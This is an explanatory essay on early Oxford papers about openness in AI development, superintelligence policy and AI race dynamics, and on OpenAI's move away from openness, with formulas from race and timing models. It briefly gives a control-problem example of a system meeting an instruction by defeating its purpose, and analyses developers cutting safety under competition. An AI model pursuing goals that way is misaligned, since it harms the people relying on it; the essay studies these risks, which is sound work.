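# Early Oxford analyses of openness in AI development and policy aims for superintelligence, and OpenAI's retreat from openness

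## Oxford, OpenAI and the question of openness in 2015 and 2016

In 2016 researchers at the University of Oxford circulated two papers about artificial intelligence (AI) that would surpass human abilities. The first, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about openness, and considers whether the world gains or loses when AI developers publish their code and ideas. Bostrom wrote the second with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Carrick Flynn, a lawyer by training. It is about desiderata, the properties that a good policy should have, other things equal, if machines far more capable than people are on the way. OpenAI, a research laboratory that launched in December 2015 with openness in its name, was a few months old when the first paper appeared. Over the next decade it became one of the leading AI companies and gave up much of that openness. Some of the reasons its leaders gave resemble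 arguments in the Oxford papers.

### The institute and the book

Both papers came out of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 and directed until it closed. The institute's closing statement described a group of philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists who studied "big-picture questions for human civilization". It started with three years of funding. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an oral history by one of its researchers (Sandberg, 2024), puts its salaried research staff at three besides the director in its early years, and its total staff at about 40 at its peak, just before the pandemic. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, and Bostrom left the university, as Daily Nous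 reported in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*.

The institute worked on other subjects before AI. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to humanity's survival, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) summarises the argument: a machine with general intelligence like ours could design a better version of itself, which could design a better one again, until the result was far more intelligent than humans. Bostrom saw no special reason to expect the resulting system to share human goals, since a mind's capability and its goals can vary independently. The book sold over 250,000 copies, according to *AI*, a case study that the University of Oxford submitted to the 2021 national research assessment. Elon Musk, later a co-founder of OpenAI, was among those who publicly recommended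 it.

### The vocabulary

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, define superintelligence as general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive capacities and can bring about revolutionary advances across a very wide range of sectors. A system that could take over nearly all human work, including scientific research, would qualify, but a program that could only beat every human at chess would not. They assumed such a system and considered what would follow, without arguing that it was likely. In a footnote, they added that most machine-learning researchers thought human-level machine intelligence more likely than not by 2050 or 2060, depending on the survey. Those surveys are weak support for any particular date. Sandberg, whose institute ran several of them, reports that the experts showed little consensus and that there is good reason to doubt their answers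 as forecasts.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed hundreds of millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not be one. Bostrom was mainly concerned with risks that people create, and he set aside natural ones, such as asteroid impacts, as too small over the relevant period to affect the analysis.

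Bostrom judged openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. For example, a system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might delete half the names, which follows the instruction but defeats its purpose. A far more capable system could make a mistake of this kind that nobody could undo. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever commands advanced AI uses it for the common good. If a military junta had a perfectly obedient superintelligence, the control problem would be solved but the political problem would be much worse. A policy can therefore help with one problem while worsening the other, and Bostrom thought openness might have this effect.

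Two further terms describe how power might be distributed once advanced AI exists. A singleton is a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. The term refers only to coordination, so a democratic world government and a planetary dictatorship would both be singletons, and someone can want a singleton but dread a dictatorship. In a multipolar outcome, several independent actors hold advanced AI and none can impose coordination on the others. This would happen if a handful of companies and governments had systems of similar strength.

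Bostrom gave an example to show why spreading power widely might not be the safer option. In it, biotechnology matures to the point where engineering a devastating microorganism is cheap but protecting against it remains prohibitively expensive. He expected that, with many independent actors, someone would eventually release it by accident, for blackmail or in a war, and that each additional actor with access would make this harder to avoid. The example depends on attack being much easier than defence. Bostrom did not claim to know whether this would be true in biotechnology or any other field, only that the safety of a world without global coordination depends on whether it is. He also worried that, before advanced AI arrives, close competition might leave no developer able to pause for safety work.

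### How open AI research was in early 2016

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, used "openness" to cover open source code, open science and open data, along with openness about safety techniques, capabilities and an organisation's goals. By default, he meant releasing all relevant source code and platforms into the public domain as soon as practicable, and publishing freely about algorithms and insights from the research. He treated these as separate dimensions, each a matter of degree. A laboratory might publish all its papers but keep its data private. His default definition does not mention a trained model's weights, the numerical parameters that others need to run the model themselves. Later disputes about OpenAI's releases are largely about weights, so applying the paper to those disputes takes some interpretation.

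Bostrom wrote that the leading developers worked with "a high but not maximal degree of openness". Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers, which carry papers before peer review. They sometimes released the source code too, which made it easier for outsiders to replicate and build on the results. All four companies had also released open-source platforms that researchers and students used to build their own machine-learning systems. Ideas also spread when staff and interns changed employers.

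Many other companies kept their work more secret, particularly those closer to applications. Many important data sets were public, but many others were proprietary. Bostrom described ways that even the most open large laboratories could have gone further, such as keeping webcams and microphones always on so that outsiders could listen to research conversations and management meetings, or hiring out employees as consultants to groups working on similar problems.

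Bostrom's description is short and gives neither a count of papers nor an estimate of what the companies held back. It was probably enough for his purpose, because he was mainly asking whether somewhat more openness than the field already had would do good or harm. It is less useful for assessing a large move in the other direction, such as a laboratory going from publishing most of its research to publishing little of it.

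OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit in December 2015, and Bostrom remarked that it had openness "explicitly built into its brand identity". Musk argued at the time that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible.

Others were already arguing about whether such openness was wise. In August, Krakovna (2016) looked back in *Clopen AI* on a year of discussion that included OpenAI's announcement, a blog post titled "Should AI Be Open?", a response to that post and Bostrom's paper. She found disagreement both inside and outside the AI safety community, and thought many people were right to fear a concentration of power over advanced AI. Bostrom knew of no academic work directly on the subject, and he presented his own as preliminary.

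### How the two papers reached print

The openness paper first appeared as the Oxford institute's 26-page Technical Report 2016-1. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, a grant profile from the Future of Life Institute, dates it to April 2016. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), a technology publisher's list of recommended reading, linked to it on 4 May. The peer-reviewed journal *Global Policy* accepted the paper on 25 November 2016, and the Oxford institute announced this in December. The article appeared online on 9 February 2017 as Bostrom (2017), *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, and is on pages 135 to 148 of the May 2017 issue (volume 8, issue 2).

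The journal version has a box of four policy implications at the front, but its description of the industry is almost word for word the same as the technical report's and so reflects early 2016. The May 2017 issue still refers to "the recently announced OpenAI initiative", which was by then nearly a year and a half old.

The desiderata paper changed more. Bostrom and Dafoe were still working on it when Kumar's profile came out at the end of September 2016. It then circulated as a working paper, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016), of which version 3.4 is dated 2016. The authors revised it substantially in 2018 and renamed it twice, first as "Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI" and then, in version 4.3, as "Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach". The vector field represents the direction in which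 superintelligence should push a policy position, whatever the starting position.

In the working paper's abstract, Bostrom and colleagues wrote that machine superintelligence "could plausibly be developed in the coming decades or century", but by 2018 they called it a speculative prospect and declined to argue for its plausibility. The final text appeared in 2020 in S. Matthew Liao's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, pp. 293–326). Symons (2025), in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, traces much of that volume to a 2016 conference at New York University.

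OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, in April 2018. The working paper is older than the Charter, but version 4.3 probably is not, since it cites a House of Lords report on AI from that same month. A passage that resembles the Charter and appears only in version 4.3 is not evidence that Oxford had the idea first.

### Dafoe, Flynn and the governance programme

Dafoe was a professor at Yale when he and Bostrom began the desiderata paper, and Flynn was helping Dafoe set up a research group on the global politics of AI. Flynn had a law degree from Yale. Bostrom recalls in Sandberg's history that Flynn came to the institute as a volunteer and at first did the most basic office work. In the openness paper, Bostrom thanks Dafoe for comments and Flynn for help with several parts of the manuscript. He also thanks Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of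 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, so at least one leading developer knew the argument early.

Sandberg attributes the turn to governance to a worry that matches Bostrom's two problems. Even if researchers found a technical way to make AI safe, someone would still have to make sure developers used it, which was a different kind of work. Dafoe came to Oxford to lead that work. Sandberg dates Dafoe's arrival and the launch of the Governance of AI Program to 2017, while the University of Oxford dates his employment and the centre to 2018; perhaps he was formally appointed after he had started. The programme became the institute's largest team, left the university in 2021 to escape its bureaucracy, and continues as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

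Some of the governance programme's early money came from Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. He and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had financed a series of grants, including one of $1.5 million that the Future of Life Institute recommended for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy. The governance programme developed out of this centre. Kumar lists the openness paper first among the centre's publications, so Musk helped to pay for research that questioned the strategy he was defending in public.

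### Argument, foresight, influence and justification

The papers need close reading because the authors left much open. Bostrom wrote that definitive answers to questions of this kind are typically impossible, and he favoured some forms of openness while doubting others. Citing him simply as an opponent of openness leaves out most of his paper.

Whether the authors foresaw OpenAI's course depends on how specific their predictions were and whether their reasons matched OpenAI's. A warning that openness could intensify competition is a weaker prediction than a forecast that an open laboratory would close. If OpenAI stopped sharing mainly to protect its revenue, an argument about the control problem did not predict that change, even though the outcome looks the same.

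Showing influence requires evidence that people at OpenAI read the work and acted on it. OpenAI's founders were discussing by email in January 2016 whether to share less later on, about three months before the openness paper came out as a technical report. Bostrom's 2014 book could have affected that exchange, but the openness paper could have done so only if a draft was circulating privately. Musk's grant money shows an interest in the field, but it is little evidence of the paper's influence because he gave it before the paper existed. The University of Oxford had every reason to claim as much influence as it could in its 2021 case study, which listed both papers as underlying research. Yet the effect on OpenAI that it described came from a 2020 report about how developers can make their claims verifiable, which is a different subject from whether to publish models.

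An argument can justify a decision without having influenced it, and a company can cite a good argument for something it did to make money. Bostrom's case against some kinds of openness depends on certain conditions, above all that a developer with a comfortable lead could slow down to make its system safe. Defending OpenAI on these grounds would require showing that withholding a particular model preserved such a lead, and that OpenAI was prepared to use that lead to slow down and work on safety.

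## The openness paper on the gains from openness

Much of Bostrom's case for openness is that AI may advance and spread faster if developers publish their code and ideas. He treated whether openness would speed up AI and whether faster AI would be good as separate questions, and answered them first for the near term, then for the arrival of superintelligence. He also made an argument that does not depend on speed, about what outsiders could contribute to safety.

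### Whether openness speeds up AI

In the short term, openness lets more people use the software and knowledge about algorithms that a laboratory already has. Economists call these non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. If one hospital runs a published algorithm for reading X-rays, another can run it too, at almost no extra cost. Bostrom expected this effect to be positive but small, because so much was already public in 2016.

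Over a longer period, someone also has to pay for new research, and here he drew on an argument that goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Once an idea exists, society does best if everyone can have it for the cost of copying it (static efficiency). But then the firm that paid for the research earns little from it, and firms that foresee this will invest less. A temporary monopoly, through a patent or a trade secret, makes existing ideas more expensive but encourages new ones (dynamic efficiency). For example, a firm might spend $50 million on a better speech recogniser if it could charge for licences, but not if its rivals could sell the same system a week later.

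Several incentives to invent would remain even if nobody could own ideas. Firms do original research partly to build what economists call absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use other people's research. Copying takes time, so an inventor still gets a head start. Some firms also own a complementary asset, which gains value from the new idea. In Bostrom's example, a mining company invents a way to reach difficult ore and profits from its own deposits even though its rivals copy the technique. A software company can give a program away and sell technical support for it. Researchers also want to publish because papers build their reputations. Bostrom thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, which gives a laboratory that wants to hire them a selfish reason to be open.

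Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated how strong such incentives are today, using data from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In their model, the owners of large general-purpose systems choose how open to make them, and other developers choose which to build on. They found that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so owners who choose openness must be counting mainly on later gains. This fits Bostrom's view that self-interest can support some openness. It also suggests that a company that stops expecting later gains has little commercial reason to stay open.

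The effect on progress also depends on who is choosing. Bostrom first considered a general rule, such as a change in patent law or a strong professional norm, that pushes every developer towards openness. They would all lose some monopoly profit, and research spending might fall. But they would no longer have to negotiate over overlapping patents, and researchers at different companies would duplicate less of each other's work. He thought there might be no general answer to which effect is larger. Even if progress slowed slightly, people might be better off for a while because products would be cheaper and spread faster, but a large slowdown would outweigh those benefits.

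A single laboratory that chooses more openness than would maximise its profits is a more favourable case, because its competitors keep most of their reasons to invest. Universities, which depend less on monopoly profits, have a strong tradition of sharing. But in the case of the single laboratory, Bostrom assumed that it would otherwise have spent the lost profits on consumption with no effect on technical progress. If a company would have spent them on researchers and computers instead, openness reduces its research funding, which the argument does not take into account.

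Even one developer's decision to give away its inventions can reduce innovation overall, and Bostrom cited a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul that shows how. Saint-Paul (2002), in *Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation*, imagined an economy in which firms invent products for profit while a fixed number of philanthropists invent others and give the designs away, at no cost to the economy. Competition pushes the price of products made from the free designs down to the cost of production, while patent holders charge a mark-up. More philanthropy helps growth because every new product makes the next invention cheaper. It also hurts growth because consumers shift their spending towards the cheaper products, which makes patents less profitable, so firms invent less. Growth always rises at first, but in the long run the loss of commercial inventions can be larger than the gain in free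 ones.

Whether that happens depends on how profitable the commercial sector is. Let μ be the price of a patented product divided by its cost of production, so that μ = 1.5 is a mark-up of 50%. Free invention can raise long-run growth only if

μ + μ^(−μ/(μ−1)) > 2

The left side is about 1.80 at a mark-up of 50% and 2.07 at 80%. Saint-Paul concluded that philanthropy always lowers long-run growth at mark-ups below 70%, which he considered the reasonable range. In his numerical examples it often lowered welfare as well.

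I would be wrong to read much about AI research into those numbers.

In the model, a patented product helps later inventors exactly as much as a free one, so publishing has no advantage in spreading knowledge, one of the main benefits Bostrom saw in open science. By contrast, a separate model by Saint-Paul, in *Information Sharing and Cumulative Innovation in Business Networks*, shows that when inventions build on one another, a firm can gain by giving its own away and using the improvements that others make. Bostrom thought a philanthropic funder would probably speed up progress more by being open, at least if the money went to theory or better methods rather than to a product that competes with commercial ones.

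### Whether faster AI is good in the near term

Bostrom expected large benefits from faster progress. Road accidents were killing an estimated 1.2 million people a year, and self-driving vehicles might eventually prevent most of those deaths. The consulting firm McKinsey had forecast an economic impact of several trillion dollars a year by 2025, although its figure also included technologies other than AI, such as 3D printing.

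He also listed dangers, including autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, surveillance of political dissidents and accidents in systems that depend on complex software. A developer can withhold the code for a weapon but cannot withhold basic machine learning research in the same way, because the same methods serve almost every application, good or bad.

For each danger he suggested a favourable possibility: automated weapons might kill fewer bystanders, and surveillance might reduce crime. He treated job losses and inequality as a continuation of earlier automation. The Industrial Revolution was very hard on many workers but eventually made people much richer, and he likewise expected AI's economic gains to outweigh its harm. He concluded that, from a near-term perspective, "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable". The evidence for this is mostly the history of other technologies.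 Pairing each danger with a possible benefit shows that the net effect is uncertain, but gives little reason to think that the benefits are as large as the harms.

Recent data on open models allow a partial check. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Open models reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones at release and cost 87% less to run, yet they handled only 20% of the traffic, MIT Sloan reported. Closed models earned roughly 96% of the revenue, according to ITPro. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers could have saved another $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models that were both better and cheaper.

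These findings support Bostrom's expectation that openness makes technology cheap. They give weaker support to his expectation that it spreads the technology, because most customers did not take the cheaper option and so missed the estimated billions in savings. Nagle and Yue also extrapolated that total from one service to the whole market. Usage can change quickly, and in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* the investor Tunguz later put open models at 69.1% of the traffic he could classify on the same service. Nagle and Yue's figures cover prices and usage but not misuse, so they show a large potential benefit without settling whether the net effect is good.

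### Bringing superintelligence forward

If openness speeds up AI research in general, superintelligence may also arrive sooner. How much that matters depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, which gives strong priority to people alive now, an earlier arrival could be very valuable. Bostrom noted that almost 1% of the human population dies each year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and slow ageing, people it could have saved would die during each year of delay.

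*All countries*, a table of United Nations projections from INED, France's national institute for demographic research, gives a world population of 8.30 billion in 2026 and 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people. That is about 64 million deaths a year, or 1.2 million a week. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give a similar total of 63 million for 2025. These totals are upper limits on the lives that could be lost to a year's delay, because even a successful superintelligence would not prevent every death from its first day.

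An earlier arrival might also be more dangerous. Suppose that launching a year sooner saved all 64 million people but raised the chance of human extinction by 0.77 percentage points. The expected loss would be 0.77% of 8.30 billion people, or about 64 million, which would cancel the gain. Someone who counted only deaths among people alive today would accept any smaller increase in risk to launch a year sooner.

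A time-neutral view, which counts well-being equally whenever it occurs, leads to a very different conclusion. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a million years, a year's delay would lose about a millionth of that future, while the extra extinction risk would lose 0.77% of it, or 7,700 times as much. On this view the 64 million deaths are still terrible, but they are a reason to hurry only if hurrying adds almost nothing to the risk. Bostrom therefore thought that a time-neutral evaluation should focus on existential risk, and that earlier benefits were not clearly significant. But someone who heavily discounts the future has a reason to want the benefits soon.

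Faster AI development could raise or lower existential risk. It could raise the risk by leaving less time to solve the control problem. Bostrom expected safety research to be relatively open anyway, so more openness would speed up the rest of AI research more. Safety work might also be harder to divide among many scattered contributors. In 2016 the safety field was probably growing faster than the rest of AI, so a slower pace would have let its share of the total effort grow. More time might also bring better institutions and international coordination. He found the effect of speed on the political problem harder to judge, because it depends on how world politics changes in the meantime.

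On the other hand, superintelligence might protect humanity from other existential risks, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If those risks totaled 0.1% a year and superintelligence removed them, its arrival ten years earlier would avoid a risk of about 1%. This benefit depends on superintelligence reducing those risks, which may depend on whether the world can coordinate once it exists.

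Bostrom concluded that faster AI development is good for people alive today and uncertain for a time-neutral evaluation, but that openness has a relatively weak effect in both cases. A year's difference could matter enormously, but he expected somewhat more openness to change the date only modestly, and he gave no estimate in weeks or months. At up to 1.2 million deaths a week, even a modest change could matter a great deal to someone who holds the person-affecting view, as he acknowledged. His judgement that the effect is weak is more convincing as a comparison with the effects of openness on competition, which he thought much more important.

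### Bostrom's later paper on timing

Ten years after the openness paper, Bostrom worked out the person-affecting case in detail. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compared the development of superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He assumed that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

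(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%.

Since people could also launch later, he modelled the value of waiting. During a delay, safety research reduces the risk but people continue to die of ordinary causes. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the delay that maximises life expectancy is

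t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. For example, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a delay of about eight months. A starting risk of 50% gives about nine years, and 5% gives no delay at all. In the two cases with a delay, the wait ends when the risk of killing everyone is still about 19%. On a time-neutral view, a risk that large would justify a very long wait to reduce it.

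In Bostrom's fuller analysis, the best wait is longer if people value each extra year of life less than the one before, and shorter if life after superintelligence is much better. Old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off also favours speed. He expected safety research to advance fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He used the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for the best policy in many of his scenarios, which is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

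The 2026 paper strengthens one part of the earlier argument by showing how much risk a person-affecting view can justify for the sake of speed, but it does not make an equally strong case for openness. Openness might help developers reach the capability sooner, but it might also make competition too close for anyone to pause afterwards. Bostrom thought a pause by the leading developer was relatively attractive, and noted that any current lead is a few months.

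Bostrom left the time-neutral analysis for future work. In a note to the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on an online forum, he added that this work might never get done and that other important factors would have to be weighed before deciding which timeline is best overall. Olle Haggstrom, a critic, read the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. This fairly describes the first stage, where Bostrom favours moving quickly, but it gives too little weight to the pause. Bostrom also wrote that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

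### What outsiders could add to safety

Openness also allows people outside a laboratory to study its systems and help make them safer. Bostrom pointed out that this does not by itself favor openness, because secrecy that prevents outsiders from making a system safer also prevents them from making it more capable. He needed a reason to think that their help would improve safety more than capability.

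One reason is that developers can more easily deceive themselves about safety than about capability. A team that overestimates what its system can do will usually find out when the system fails at a task, but if it overestimates the system's safety, it may see nothing wrong until a serious accident. Outsiders are less likely to share the team's optimism, so their criticism should improve judgements about safety more than about capability. Bostrom compared this to a dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which epidemiologists from outside the field debated the risks with flu researchers.

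Outsiders may also be more altruistic. Safety is a public good, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped produce it, and a laboratory's staff probably have stronger selfish reasons to work on capability. Outside researchers and their funders might therefore put a larger share of their effort into safety. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that some volunteers might instead prefer capability work because it is more fun or shows their skill better. He offered both arguments tentatively and without measurements. The argument about optimism seems stronger, because it only requires outsiders to be less attached to the project and doesn't depend on their having better motives.

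Wider engagement could also show outsiders what AI can do and how fast it is improving, so that they can prepare for it and invest more in safety where the danger is greatest. A habit of sharing could reassure developers that they will benefit even if a rival succeeds first, giving them less reason to put speed before safety. Bostrom thought this would help with both the control problem and the political problem.

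The argument from altruism can also count against openness. If a group is exceptionally altruistic and careful, letting in less conscientious outsiders could dilute its focus on safety. But Bostrom warned in a note that nearly every group is likely to see itself this way, deservedly or not, so the argument could easily become a rationalisation for secrecy. A laboratory's confidence in its own care is therefore weak evidence that the argument applies to it. Outsiders could judge this better, but only if the laboratory showed them enough of its safety work.

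## The openness paper on competition and the ability to pause

Bostrom's main argument against openness is that sharing code and science would leave the leading developers closer together in the last stage of the race to build superintelligence. A developer with a rival just behind it might then be unable to use any safety method that takes time or weakens its system.

### How shared algorithms shorten a lead

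Developers differ in their algorithms, computing power and data. If they all publish their algorithms, or even their source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. A company that discovers a better training method and keeps it secret might stay a year ahead of a rival with the same machines. If it publishes the method, its lead shrinks to the time the rival needs to copy it. Bostrom therefore expected an open race to have more developers near the front and smaller gaps between them.

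A small lead is most dangerous if developers can finish the safety work only after they have built the system. Some control methods might depend on the details of a particular AI, so nobody could install or test them earlier. In Bostrom's example, this work takes six months after the rest of the AI is fully functional. A developer with a nine-month lead could do the work and still launch three months before anyone else. A developer with a two-month lead would still have four months of work left when a less careful rival was ready to launch, and might then lose its influence over what followed.

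Bostrom added that a large enough pool of competitors would probably contain at least one willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. He gave no figures, but if each developer independently had a 10% chance of being that reckless, the chance that at least one would be is 27% with three developers and 88% with twenty. Twenty developers would also find it harder than three to agree to wait.

A safety method can also reduce an AI's performance. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a close race, a developer that accepted this handicap alone could lose its lead. A coalition far ahead in technology or computing power could accept it, at least for a while. In that time, researchers might find control methods that don't slow the AI down, and the coalition might reach a global agreement to permanently prevent the launch of faster but less desirable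 systems, though this would be a lot to achieve before its lead ran out.

The six months and the factor of a hundred are illustrations, not estimates. If developers could finish the control work in advance and share it with everyone, or if a safe system worked as well as an unsafe one, a small lead would do much less harm. Bostrom's argument depends on safety causing a long delay or a large loss of performance at the end of development, and nobody knew in 2016 whether it would.

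### The race model

The Oxford researchers Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already put part of this argument into mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which describes a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. The journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2016, and Bostrom cited it in the openness paper.

Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety level 0.9 scores 0.3, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 0.8 and safety level 0.2, which scores 0.6. The winner's AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

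The maximum μ represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, a team gains one point by dropping every precaution, while skill can differ by up to ten points. If μ is 0.5, dropping precautions can outweigh any difference in skill.

The teams also differ from a single cautious developer in how they feel about losing. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds and has no reason to cut corners, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

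Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They began with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each such win is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the cost balance when

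s = μ/(en)

up to the maximum of 1. Below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety, and so does doubling the enmity.

If every team knows every capability, the result depends on the best team's lead over the next best, Δ. The best team always wins, but it chooses a safety level of only Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams. Suppose its lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is at least as good. If the leader took any more precautions, the second team would have a reason to cut corners and overtake it. Adding teams lowers safety further, because the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1).

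In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take more risks. With μ = 2, the formulas for the three versions give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
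| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information raises the risk here because teams can tell when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners, and a leader that knows a rival is close must cut safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to knowing nothing, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers now publish benchmark scores, which brings the race closer to the version where everyone knows everything, although companies still keep some of their best models private.

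Neither result always holds. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. Sharing information about capabilities can also reduce the risk when skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams and both μ and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if they know each other's.

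The model has no variable for openness, so its effect has to be inferred from other variables. Shared code would probably increase the number of teams and narrow the differences in skill, which usually raises the risk. But it might also reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues listed sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to build trust, along with joint projects and common aims. These effects can cancel exactly in the version without information, where doubling the number of teams and halving their enmity would leave the level of safety unchanged. The model therefore supports Bostrom's argument only if openness raises the risk through competition more than it lowers it by reducing enmity.

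Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. OpenAI's later promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to success would work in a similar way.

The model is more useful for showing that a team can rationally accept a high risk of disaster, even though a disaster is the worst outcome for everyone. Its percentages are not forecasts. The teams choose their level of safety once and the race has no timeline, so none of them can literally pause. They also know exactly how dangerous their own systems are, while real developers may not.

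### Small groups and the last idea

Openness also affects who is likely to win. Bostrom illustrated this in a note with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Suppose that building advanced AI requires k key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. After y years, a lone researcher has found that idea with probability

p = 1 − e^(−ry)

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The chance of having all k ideas is p^k. A group of n researchers who share their work finds each idea with probability

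q = 1 − e^(−rny)

and has all of them with probability q^k. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

If ry = 0.1, the lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding a given idea and a group of ten has a 63% chance. If the AI requires only one idea, the group is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed, which is less than its tenfold advantage in size. If the AI requires five ideas, the group has about a 10% chance of success and the lone researcher has a 1 in 128,000 chance, so the group is about 12,900 times as likely to succeed.

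The difference arises because people who don't share their findings must each find every missing idea themselves. If one idea is missing, the chance that someone finds it is 63% whether ten people work separately or as a team. If five are missing and nobody shares, the chance that any of the ten finds all five is less than 0.01%.

Closed development resembles the case with five ideas because each developer has to make all the discoveries itself, which strongly favours large laboratories. If researchers publish the first four ideas, everyone is looking for the fifth, and a group's chance of finding it first is roughly proportional to its size. A group with 1% of the world's researchers would have about a 1% chance. Openness could therefore make it more likely that a small group gains control of the future, the opposite of what Musk hoped.

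This only works if a small group that has the final idea can use it. Bostrom had in mind a hardware overhang, in which enough computing power already exists and only the right algorithm is missing. If the winning system needs a vast data centre, a small group without one cannot build it, even with the final idea.

### Who gains power

Bostrom expected openness to increase the influence of existing governments and wealthy institutions if hardware is the bottleneck, and to reduce it if software is. He noted that computing power is fairly widely distributed across countries, that money can buy it and that governments have some ability to control it, while algorithmic breakthroughs depend more on luck and can happen in a single laboratory. He did not know which would be the bottleneck, so he left the overall effect open.

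The evidence from recent models is also inconclusive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is about eleven times higher, though it labels that figure speculative. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. By these estimates, Moonshot came close to GPT-5 five months later with much less computing power, but it still needed far more than a small group of volunteers could afford.

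Openness also makes it less likely that one developer gets far enough ahead to monopolise the benefits of AI. Bostrom considered this attractive, but openness reduces the chance of a singleton too, and he thought this reduction might be catastrophic.

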